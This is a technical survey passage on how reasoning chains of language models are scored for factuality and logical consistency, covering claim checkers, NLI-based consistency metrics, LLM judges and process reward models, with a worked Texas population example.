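Splitting a text into claims can cause errors besides lost context. *TriQua* (2026) lists others that researchers have catalogued, including ambiguous claims, claims split too finely and claims whose meaning has changed.

Some of these metrics also measure how many supported claims a text contains. If S of a text's T claims are supported, precision is P = S/T and recall is Rₖ = min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. It suits long answers but not short chains. With K = 20, a chain of four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1@K is only 0.33.

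Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested how far such scores can be trusted. They retrained one base model with five published methods for improving factuality and scored the results with VeriScore. Changing the evidence source, K or the judge moved the scores more than any of the five methods did. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore also counted claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. Removing those claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method whose model wrote long answers. One method had rewarded its model for supported claims regardless of relevance, and 36% of that model's biographies contained irrelevant ones.

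Two scores are comparable only if the same judge produced them from the same evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs four claim-splitting metrics on the same model, GPT-5.4, so that differences between judges cannot explain differences between the scores.

### Unsupported and contradicted claims

FActScore gives a claim no credit whether the source contradicts it or does not mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked "not supported" in biographies by PerplexityAI, a system with web search. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. For another seven, annotators inferred the error from the lack of any mention, as when an actress's page did not list a film the biography said she had appeared in. Five were subjective statements, one was irrelevant, one came from an error in Wikipedia, and three were labelling mistakes.

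*LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopaedia articles written by a language model, uses a judge that labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Under the judge's prompt, a claim counts as refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with it. According to the paper, a judge without this rule treats missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the measured rate of false claims.

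The distinction can also disappear later, when a program combines its verdicts. *DeepFact* (2026) compares checkers that split sentences into claims with checkers that judge whole sentences. It labels a sentence contradictory if any of its claims is contradictory, inconclusive if any of the remaining sentences' claims is inconclusive, and supported otherwise. For the final evaluation, it merges "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". If steps 1 and 2 of the Texas chain were checked against a page about Texas alone, both would be labeled "unsupported", although one is false and the other is true.

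Some tools merge the categories on purpose. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents an interface for inspecting a model's reasoning. To miss few real errors, the interface flags a step as a factual error if the search finds no sources or conflicting ones, and users dismiss the false alarms. This is reasonable when a person reviews every flag, but a score computed automatically from the flags would count the false alarms as errors.

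### Missing, scattered and wrong evidence

A search can fail because the collection lacks the evidence or because the query did not find it. Adding more documents helps with both problems, but it also brings in passages about the wrong year or about a different subject with the same name. In REVEAL, a better search would have found evidence for only a few of the true steps labelled "unsupported".

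Some claims can be checked only by combining two passages. Suppose one paragraph gives the population of Texas as 29.53m and another gives California's as 39.24m. A checker that compares step 3, "Thus Texas has a bigger population," with one paragraph at a time will find neither support nor contradiction. Giving it all the evidence at once solves this in principle, but it must still find the relevant sentences and combine them correctly.

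Other claims depend on background knowledge that sources don't state. An encyclopaedia that gives the population of Texas as "29,530,000" supports "29.53m" only if the reader knows that "m" means million. Judges differ in how much such knowledge they allow. The *LLMpedia* prompt accepts a claim that "follows directly" from the evidence, and the *FaithRL* prompt accepts one "directly inferred" from it, but neither phrase specifies how much background knowledge an inference may use.

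A source can also be wrong or contradict itself. Min and colleagues found one such case among the 30 they examined. A Wikipedia table correctly listed one award that a producer won for a film, but the text credited him with several, and PerplexityAI repeated the text. A program that retrieved the text instead of the table would have marked the false claim as supported. Sources can also conflict when neither is wrong, as when a census count and a later estimate give different populations for the same state.

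A citation written by the model is not good evidence that a sentence is supported, so a program still has to check the cited text. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### Checking the facts in a reasoning chain

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, applied web search to medical reasoning. Their benchmark contains 1,453 patient cases drawn from published case reports. Their scoring system, the Reasoning Evaluator, uses GPT-4o to sort each step into one of four classes: citation of the input, repetition of an earlier conclusion, redundancy, or reasoning that adds something new. Only the last class counts as effective (eᵢ = 1). For each effective step, GPT-4o writes search terms, summarises the top three web pages and decides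 whether the step agrees with them (cᵢ = 1) or not (cᵢ = 0). The score is the share of effective steps that pass:

Factuality = Σᵢ cᵢ / Σᵢ eᵢ

In the Texas chain, the last step would probably count as repetition, which leaves three steps to score. An accurate search would support only the California figure, so the factuality score would be 1/3. Step 3 would also fail, even though its inference is valid.

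The sorting can let a misquotation of the input go unchecked. If the question had supplied both population figures, step 1 could be mistaken for a citation of the input, and the wrong digit would never reach the search. The same could happen when a chain misquotes a patient's blood test.

Qiu and colleagues tested five reasoning models available in early 2025. When the models had all the examination results, the factuality of their diagnostic reasoning ranged from 84.02% for QwQ to 98.23% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Most scored lower when they had to request examinations first and could miss some, perhaps because they guessed the missing results. In treatment planning, most models' reasoning exceeded 95% factuality, but their plans did not reliably match the treatment in the case report, and the highest precision was 30.65%.

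Four people checked the evaluator's work on 100 cases for each component and found 99% of its factuality judgements correct. This shows that the evaluator rarely rejects true steps, but it is weak evidence of how often the evaluator catches false ones. If 95% of the steps are true, a sample of 100 will contain only about five false ones, and a program that approves every step will be right 95% of the time.

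*SAFE* (2026), which is unrelated to the claim-splitting metric of that name, checks steps while the model is still writing. An external verifier tests whether each new step agrees with the supplied passages and with a single subject-relation-object fact, such as "Texas, population, 29.53m". If the step fails, the verifier returns a diagnosis and the model tries again. The model could thus correct the wrong digit in the Texas chain before making the comparison in step 3.

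False statements in a chain do not always affect the answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) found fabricated claims about molecules in chains that reached correct answers. Corrupting such claims changed 1–11% of the answers, while corrupting the input changed 16–78%.

### How good are current claim checkers?

A claim checker takes a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets with human labels and has 29,320 test claims. One of the datasets is REVEAL, so the test includes reasoning steps. The measure is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) writes as:

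BAcc = ½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepts, and FN is the number of supported claims that it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects, and FP is the number of unsupported claims that it accepts. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%, regardless of what share of the claims is supported.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared their checker with the six systems that had the highest averages on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The table gives the scores of the top six of these seven systems, in per cent.

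| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.51 | 90.63 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.45 | 89.0 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 90.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 91.6 |

The differences among the top scores mean little, because the 95% interval for GauntletScore, 78.47 to 80.53, includes all five of the other averages. Progress has also been slow. In 2025, *HalluGuard* already reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, all the leading systems score only about 60%.

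GauntletScore sends two fast commercial models questions about each part of a claim. Unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence, it also queries a slower frontier model. A fixed Bayesian rule combines the answers, starting from even odds, and evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. The two fast models settled 20% of the claims by themselves and were right on 98.7% of those. Hobbs and Hinson froze the program before the test and ran the test set once, which is good practice. They also founded the company that sells the program, and they keep its code and prompts private.

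Wrong figures are hard to catch even with a dedicated check. An added rule that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the document caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. That may still be an acceptable trade under balanced accuracy, because unsupported claims are much rarer in the test, so each one counts for more.

Checkers with similar average scores can make different kinds of mistakes. Across the 11 datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its fast models, used alone, accepted 89.1% of supported claims and rejected 66.6% of unsupported ones. The fast model would suit someone who wants few false alarms, but it would accept about a third of unsupported claims.

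The reliability of an accepted claim also depends on what share of all the claims are unsupported. The REVEAL portion has 400 supported claims and 1,310 unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepted 96.0% of the supported claims, about 384, and wrongly accepted 14.7% of the unsupported ones, about 193. So about a third of the reasoning steps it accepted were unsupported, even though its balanced accuracy was above 90%. If a smaller share of the steps were unsupported, the same error rates would make its acceptance more reliable.

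The benchmark also tests mostly one skill, finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined 24,100 reasoning traces produced while checking claims from LLM-AggreFact, and this was by far the most common strategy. Combining information from several places was much rarer. A checker can therefore do well on the benchmark without being good at claims like step 3, which it can refute only by combining two population figures.

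## Scoring logical consistency with entailment and contradiction models

A chain can reach a wrong conclusion even if it takes every fact correctly from its source. To catch this, a program has to compare the steps with one another. The method that needs the least computation is to give an NLI model two pieces of the chain instead of a step and a source. Some scores measure contradiction, which tests logical consistency only in the weak sense, while others measure entailment, which tests it in the strong sense. As in factual scoring, contradiction checks tend to accept too many bad steps, and entailment checks tend to reject too many good ones.

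### Comparing every pair of steps

The Self-Consistency score of Golovneva and colleagues compares each step hᵢ with every earlier step hⱼ and subtracts the highest probability of contradiction from 1:

1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs with j < i

The Texas chain has four steps and so six pairs of steps, none of which conflict. If the NLI model's highest contradiction probability for any pair is 0.04 (an illustrative value), the chain scores 0.96. The wrong digit in step 1 does not affect the score, because no other step gives the true population of Texas.

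As with the source-consistency score, taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long chains. A chain of N steps has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 steps give 435 pairs and 100 steps give 4,950. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the same counts for sets of claims. If an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs, and its errors are independent, a consistent chain of four steps has a 6% chance of at least one false alarm, and one of 30 steps has a 99% chance.

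A real contradiction is not always a fault either. If a model wrote "Texas population is 39.53m," then "No, it is 29.53m," and then reached the right answer, the score would fall close to 0 because the model had corrected itself. Reasoning models often correct themselves, so the score suits the short, direct chains that Golovneva and colleagues designed it for.

### Premises and conclusions within a step

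*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of scores that evaluate reasoning within each step as well as across steps. For example, the Texas argument can be written as a single step: "Texas has 39.53m people and California has 39.24m, so Texas has a bigger population." ReCEval splits this sentence into three claims, called reasoning content units, and labels two as premises and one as the conclusion. The last claim is normally the conclusion, but a claim that follows "because" or "since" counts as a premise.

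The first score is the probability that the premises of step i entail its conclusion:

intra-correct(i) = P_entail(premise unitsᵢ; conclusion unitᵢ)

The program joins the premise units into one text, so the NLI model receives both population figures together. A good model should give the Texas sentence a high score. If someone corrected the figure to 29.53m and left the conclusion unchanged, the score should drop to nearly 0. Prasad and colleagues also chose to give low scores to conclusions that are neutral to their premises, to catch claims that nothing in the step supports.

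The original Texas chain shows how much this score depends on punctuation. It splits its argument into four sentences with one claim each, so no step has a premise to test its conclusion against. Joining the sentences with "and" and "so" puts premises and conclusions in the same step, where the score can compare them, without changing the argument.

ReCEval also checks each conclusion for contradiction with what came before:

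inter-correct(i) = 1 − max P_contr(r; conclusion unitᵢ)

Here r ranges over the sentences of the input and the conclusions of all earlier steps. The formula leaves out the premises of earlier steps. Prasad and colleagues found that this made no difference on their data, where the premises mostly repeat the input. The omission could matter when a chain introduces its own facts. One step might read "Texas has 39.53m people, so it is a large state," and a later one "Texas has 29.53m people, so it is smaller than California." Both figures are in premises, so the program never compares them.

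### A relaxed test based on predictability

People often leave out a premise, as in "Texas has 39.53m people, so it has more than California." Strict entailment rejects this step because California's figure is missing. For such cases ReCEval has a more forgiving version of its first score, based on pointwise V-information (PVI). It measures how much easier the premises make it for a language model to produce the conclusion:

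PVI(x → y) = −log g′[∅](y) + log g[x](y)

In this formula, x stands for the premises and y for the conclusion. g[x](y) is the probability that a model gives the conclusion when it receives the premises, and g′[∅](y) is the probability from a second model that receives no premises. V is the family of models that both belong to, here T5-large, so PVI counts only information that such a model can use. Prasad and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the conclusion's tokens (words or parts of words), so that length alone does not lower the result.

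The following example uses invented average token probabilities and logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits.

| Premises | Conclusion | Without premises | With premises | PVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures | Texas has more people | 0.1 | 0.4 | log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 |
| Texas figure only | Texas has more people | 0.1 | 0.2 | log₂(0.2/0.1) = 1 |
| Both figures | California has more people | 0.1 | 0.05 | log₂(0.05/0.1) = −1 |

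A value above zero counts as correct and any other value as incorrect, so the step with the missing premise passes and the reversed conclusion fails.

The drawback of this tolerance is that a conclusion can be predictable without being valid. For example, "Texas covers a huge area, so it has more people than California" is a bad inference, but the premise might still make the conclusion easier to predict. PVI also has no fixed maximum, and the T5 models must be trained on correct chains from the same kind of task.

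ReCEval uses the same quantity for a separate score, informativeness, which measures how much a step helps a model predict the final answer given the steps before it. Informativeness does not measure correctness. The false figure for Texas should score well because it makes the chain's answer, "Texas", easier to predict. For each score, ReCEval gives the whole chain the value of its lowest-scoring step.

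### Comparing only neighbouring steps

RQEval, a framework from Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, rates models on six qualities, one of which is "local logical coherence". For a set of N answers, where answer i has nᵢ sentences, the score is:

LS = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ [1/(nᵢ − 1)] Σⱼ ψ(sⱼ, sⱼ₊₁)

The indicator ψ is 1 if the NLI model's most likely label for a pair of consecutive sentences is "contradiction", and 0 otherwise. The Texas chain has three such pairs and no contradictions, so its consistency score is 1.

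This score avoids the large number of comparisons in long chains. Because it averages over pairs, one detected contradiction lowers it only slightly, whether the contradiction is real or a false alarm. In an answer of 101 sentences, a single contradiction between neighbouring sentences lowers the score only to 0.99.

Contradictions between sentences further apart have no effect. Prasad and colleagues measured the effect of such a restriction by inserting a "not" into conclusions of correct chains and testing whether their own contradiction score dropped. They used Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 if the score separates altered from unaltered chains perfectly and 0 if it does not separate them. It was 0.90 when the program compared each conclusion with all earlier ones, and 0.79 when it compared each conclusion only with the previous one.

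A one-sentence answer has no sentence pairs, so the formula would divide by zero. By convention it receives 1.0, which means a model that replies only "Texas" gets a perfect coherence score without showing any reasoning. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn that a high score "should not be interpreted as evidence of deep reasoning soundness". It means only that the NLI model found no contradiction between neighbouring sentences.

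Their results support the warning. They tested seven models on 975 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Phi-2, a small open model, had the highest coherence (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest coherence (0.759) but the second-highest accuracy (71.9%). Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.435 to 0.291.

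Şenol and colleagues take this as a sign that coherence captures something accuracy misses. They may be right, but a score that consisted mostly of classifier errors could also be uncorrelated with accuracy. Only a comparison with human judgements of the same chains could distinguish these explanations.

### What comparing steps in pairs cannot detect

NLI models are weak at judging the inferences in real chains, but some failures would remain even if the models made no mistakes. The table gives the scores a faultless model would produce for four chains, and the last column shows whether all the steps in each chain could be true together.

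| Chain | All pairs (Golovneva) | Neighbours (RQEval) | Jointly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas has 39.53m; California has 39.24m; thus Texas has more people; the answer is Texas | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Texas has 39.53m; California has 39.24m; thus California has more people; the answer is California | 1 | 1 | No |
| Texas has 39.53m; California has 39.24m; Texas has 29.53m; the answer is California | 0 | 1 | No |
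| Texas borders Mexico; Sacramento is the capital of California; thus California has more people; the answer is California | 1 | 1 | Yes |

**Unrelated truths.** The bottom chain in the table consists of true sentences that don't support its conclusion. It gets full marks because true sentences can't contradict one another. A contradiction check will therefore give a perfect score to any list of true sentences, even if they are unrelated to each other or to the question.

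Prasad and colleagues saw this weakness when they replaced conclusions in correct chains with irrelevant sentences. In one altered chain, the conclusion "classification is a kind of process" came after a premise about shape as a property of objects. Somers' D for these errors was 0.14 with the contradiction score and 0.71 with entailment inside the step. For conclusions with an inserted "not", the contradiction score did slightly better, at 0.90 against 0.84 for entailment.

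A reasoning chain can pass an entailment check at every step and still not establish the conclusion. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a theorem prover to test each step against the problem's premises, then separately tests whether the true steps are enough to establish the right verdict on the conclusion.

**Joint contradictions.** Any two of the statements "A is taller than B," "B is taller than C," and "C is taller than A" can be true together, but all three cannot, because A would have to be taller than itself. The first two, for example, are true if A, B and C are 190, 180 and 170 cm tall. The second chain in the table fails in the same way, because either population figure is compatible with California having more people, but the two figures together are not.

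Comparing larger groups of steps still misses contradictions that appear only when even more steps are considered together. He and colleagues show that for any N of 3 or more there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims that is consistent in every pair and inconsistent as a whole. They relate the construction to graph colouring. For example, suppose four people each join one of three teams, and six claims state, one for each pair of people, that the two are on different teams. Any five of these claims can be true together, because the two people in the sixth can share a team, but all six cannot, because at least two of the four people must share a team. A program that checked every group of up to five claims would therefore miss the contradiction.

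The alternative to judging statements in pairs is to give the model all of them at once. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, compared the two approaches using GPT-4o, an older model, on small sets of statements. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent sets. On Set-SNLI, where some contradictions appear only when three or more sentences are combined, GPT-4o scored 0.493 when it judged pairs and 0.710 when it judged whole sets. Calling every set inconsistent would have scored 0.416.

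Missed joint contradictions explain only part of that difference. In the other dataset, Set-LConVQA, every inconsistent set contains two statements that directly conflict, so a perfect pairwise check would find every inconsistent set. But GPT-4o scored only 0.566 when checking pairs, compared with 0.926 when checking whole sets. Song and colleagues observed that the pairwise method tended to classify sets as inconsistent, as expected when one wrongly flagged pair is enough to make the whole set count as inconsistent.

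They also trained a small model to judge whole sets. It scored 0.981 on Set-SNLI after training on that dataset, but only 0.432 after training on Set-LConVQA alone, which is hardly better than labeling every set inconsistent. Anyone who uses such a model on reasoning chains would first need to test it on them.

Finding which statements conflict is harder than noticing that some do. He and colleagues gave models sets of about 30 claims and asked for the largest subset that could be true together. On claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept. Their alternative procedure repeatedly divides an inconsistent set until it finds a minimal conflict, a group of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. It then deletes just enough claims to break the conflicts it has found. With this procedure, the same model kept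 97%. On claims from another dataset, FEVER, asking directly worked slightly better (98% against 96%). The conflicts inserted into the VitaminC sets were all between two claims, so this test provides little evidence about contradictions that involve more than two, like the one about height.

**Joint support.** Checking entailment between pairs of steps has the same problem. Step 3 of the Texas chain needs both population figures. Given only step 1, California might have 50 million people, and given only step 2, Texas might have 10 million. Testing step 3 against one earlier step at a time will therefore give it a low score.

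Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, found a solution that omits a necessary premise in P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with human-written solutions. One premise states that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and another that he belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. Together they entail that some German politician belonged to both bodies, but neither does so alone. The solution cites only the second premise.

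Joining the earlier steps into one text before testing for entailment solves this, but creates a new risk if those steps contradict each other. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, because no situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. If a chain gives the population of Texas as both 39.53m and 29.53m, it entails that Texas has both more and fewer people than California. An NLI model may not follow this rule exactly, but an entailment score for such a chain would mean little. Ansari and Liza therefore test the premises for consistency first, and do not count a step as supported if its premises are inconsistent.

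### When strict entailment rejects a good step

Writers leave out information they expect readers to supply. For example, the last step of the Texas chain, "So the answer is Texas," follows from "Thus Texas has a bigger population" only if the reader knows that the question asked for the bigger state. A strict test given only the earlier steps should mark the last step "neutral", even though it isn't a mistake.

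Ansari and Liza measured how often this happens to careful human writers. Each step in a P-FOLIO solution lists the premises or earlier steps that it uses. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a solver tested whether the cited premises entailed each step. Of 1,305 steps, 230 (18%) failed. When the solver received all the original premises of the problem instead, 191 of the 230 passed.

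Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to faulty translation and 7 to errors in the dataset. On this evidence, only about one failure in eleven was a reasoning error, and most of the rest came from missing or mismatched citations. The effect on whole solutions was larger because a single failed step fails the solution. Only 202 of 386 solutions passed every check.

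These problems were a favourable case because the missing premise was usually written down somewhere, whereas in ordinary chains it may not be. For example, "Dallas is in Texas, so it is in the United States" relies on a fact that most writers would not state. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume all the necessary knowledge is in the input or the steps. An NLI model has some background knowledge from training and may classify the Dallas step as entailed, but the user can't easily tell which unstated premises the model will supply.

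### Choosing the premises for each step

An entailment model that receives too few premises rejects valid steps. If it receives the whole reasoning chain, it has to find the two relevant sentences among many, and irrelevant text makes language models less accurate at mathematics. The remedy is to check each step against only the earlier steps it relies on, as with the links in ReasoningFlow.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as statements that together are enough to verify it, and that are no longer enough if any one of them is removed. In the Texas chain, the premises of step 3 are steps 1 and 2, and the premises of step 4 are step 3 and the question. *When the Chain Breaks* has GPT-5 choose the premises, using a prompt that treats the question as "Step 0"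 so that GPT-5 can choose the question too.

Language models are fairly good at identifying premises. On chains from four mathematics datasets, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the true premises, and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%. Between 14% and 31% of the steps these models selected were not premises, but Mukherjee and colleagues consider this less serious than missing a premise, because only a missing premise prevents verification.

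The models did worse when they judged earlier steps one at a time. GPT-4o's F1 on GSM8K chains with wrong answers fell from 90 to 78. GPT-4o tended to select steps that mattered only indirectly, as if step 1 of the Texas chain were a direct premise of step 4.

Mukherjee and colleagues then had models look for errors in two ways. In the baseline, the model read the question and the whole chain so far and classified the next step as correct, wrong or based on an earlier error. In the other method, the model first selected the premises, then checked the step's mathematics in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. The table gives the percentage of steps from MATH problems that each model classified correctly.

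| Model | All chains, full context | All chains, selected premises | Right-answer chains, full context | Right-answer chains, selected premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 54.9 | 90.6 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8 | 75.5 | 96.2 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 76.5 | 98.6 | 91.8 |

The three larger models gained 6 to 10 percentage points overall. On the easier GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 71.4% to 81.9%. However, every model in the table became more likely to reject good steps, and the smallest did so often enough that it performed better with the full context. Someone who mainly wants to avoid rejecting good steps might still prefer the baseline.

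The largest gain was on propagated errors, such as step 3 of the Texas chain. In GSM8K chains with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of these steps with the full context and 58% with selected premises. In the second case, once the model had found the original error, a program helped by following the links from premises to conclusions and labelling the affected steps.

Some of the improvement may therefore come from splitting the work into separate checks rather than from the shorter context. The reference labels came largely from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five.

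Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, argue against looking for the smallest set of premises when the reasoning is in ordinary prose, because a mistake in the selection makes the check that depends on it unreliable. Their program instead gives the model every paragraph that has already passed, and stops at the first one that fails. They tested it on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong paragraph. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy in accepting correct solutions and the accuracy in locating the first error. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

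| What the model receives | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solution at once | 59.8 | 49.4 |
| One step with its selected premises | 70.0 | 66.5 |
| One paragraph with all earlier paragraphs that passed | 78.1 | 72.7 |

Both step-by-step methods beat a single judgement of the whole solution. The comparison between the two methods is less reliable, because Fang and colleagues took the figures for the selected-premises method from a public reply by Mukherjee and colleagues instead of running it themselves.

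Checking each step against only its minimal premises works well when the links between steps are explicit. Fang and colleagues built a task in which each number in a triangle is the sum of the two above it, so every addition has exactly two known premises. In one setting, the triangles had eight starting numbers and about half the triangles contained a single wrong digit. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 49.5 when it judged the whole calculation at once and 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time.

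## Scoring steps with language-model judges and trained verifiers

Many researchers now use a general-purpose language model as a judge because it can read a whole chain of reasoning, redo its arithmetic and explain its verdict, whereas an NLI classifier can only label a pair of texts. A language-model judge needs only a prompt. The main alternative is a process reward model, which researchers train to score every step. "Verifier" is a common name for both.

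### Three judging tasks

Lee and Hockenmaier describe three tasks for a judge: grade the whole chain, find the first wrong step, or decide whether one step is correct given the question and the steps before it.

Grading the whole chain takes a single call to the model, but one grade does not show where the chain fails. An early example, *SocREval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2024), had GPT-4 grade chains without a reference chain. A prompt modelled on the Socratic method improved GPT-4's grading on four datasets with human labels.

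*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the task of finding the first error because it avoids the dispute over propagated errors. In the Texas chain, the first error is in step 1. However, this task does not judge later steps, so its result cannot show what share of the steps is correct.

Judging every step gives the most detail, but the prompt has to state whether a step that follows from an earlier error counts as wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks a step wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one, as in a mathematics competition where only a fully correct proof earns full marks. Under that rule, only step 2 of the Texas chain is correct and the chain scores 1/4. If the judge accepts valid inferences from false figures, as REVEAL's annotators did, the chain scores 3/4.

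### A rubric for whole chains

Pathak and colleagues publish the full prompt for their Filtered Reasoning Score. GPT-4o-mini receives the question, the reasoning chain, the correct answer and a rubric, and returns four whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | What earns a 5 | What costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No contradictions and no digressions | Contradictions, unjustified leaps, hidden assumptions |
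| Coherence | Each step leads naturally to the next | Abrupt transitions, missing links, disorder |
| Utility | Every step is correct and necessary | Wrong calculations, repetition, circular logic |
| Factuality | Every statement is accurate and fits the problem | Invented facts, misreadings, unsupported claims |

Despite its name, the "faithfulness" item covers internal consistency and relevance, not how the model reached its answer.

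The overall score is the mean of the grades, with each grade s rescaled to (s − 1)/4. Suppose the Texas chain earns 5 for faithfulness, 5 for coherence, 4 for utility and 2 for factuality. Its score would be (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25)/4 = 0.75, despite its false premise and wrong answer. The separate factuality grade would reveal the problem.

A chain that corrects itself can score lower under the rubric. One chain in the study had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first gave the factor as 4, then found the correct value of 12, expressed confusion, repeated the calculation and ended with the right answer, 23. GPT-4o-mini graded it 2 on every criterion, for a score of 0.25. Other chains got 5 for factuality but 2 or less for faithfulness because they repeated themselves after solving the problem, so a low faithfulness grade does not always indicate a contradiction.

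Ten people graded 500 chains without seeing the grades given by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its grades were within one point of theirs 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. The 78% should be compared with the 52% expected if two graders chose numbers from 1 to 5 at random. GPT-4o-mini's grade exactly matched GPT-4o's in only half of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 41%. Such grades are better suited to comparing averages over many chains than to judging one chain. They are also cheap, at about $12 for 13,500 chains.

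### How to train a process reward model

A process reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number for each step instead of the next word. It learns from chains with labeled steps, and the labels can record two properties.

Human annotators can label the validity of each step. The best-known collection of such labels is PRM800K, which covers model-written solutions to MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, as a verifier.

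A program can label utility without any human annotators. It has a model continue the chain from step sᵢ many times and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer:

u(sᵢ) = (continuations from sᵢ with the right answer) / (all continuations from sᵢ)

Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, used labels of this kind. The method needs only questions with known answers, so it is much cheaper than paying annotators. But it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, and a wrong step can still lead there. The table shows invented results for eight continuations of four partial chains, where the right answer is California.

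| Chain so far | Is the last step correct? | Right answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas has 29.53m | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Texas has 19.53m | No | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Texas has 39.53m | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Texas has 39.53m; California has 39.24m; thus Texas has more | Yes, as an inference | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The figure of 19.53m is ten million too low, but it gets the same label as the true figure because it still puts Texas behind California. The figure of 39.53m gets some credit because two continuations correct it, while the valid inference gets none.

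Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to utility labels. First, the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so a correct first step in a hard problem can get a label near 0 if that model cannot finish the problem. Second, models often reach right answers through faulty steps. This is especially common on hard problems, where verifiers most need good labels, so the labels are least reliable there.

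### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, the test that Fang and colleagues used, has 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The models divided their solutions into paragraphs unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues first had another model redraw the paragraph breaks.

Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then marked the first wrong paragraph or declared the solution correct. They could consult a reference solution, since many hesitated when they did not know how to solve the problem. Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed, so the hardest cases to judge are under-represented. Even among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the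 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the correct GSM8K ones.

The benchmark's F1 score, the harmonic mean described in the previous section, is low when a verifier does well on only one kind of solution, and it is 0 when a verifier accepts everything. On OlympiadBench, the open model Llama-3.3-70B located the first error in 31.0% of flawed solutions and accepted 94.1% of correct ones. The ordinary mean of these two rates is 62.6, but the F1 score is 46.7.

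Process reward models that output a number require a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and applied it to all four sets.

The table gives F1 averaged over the four sets.

| Verifier | Type | Year of result | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model, utility labels | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 2024 | 56.5 |
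| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted judge | 2024 | 71.5 |
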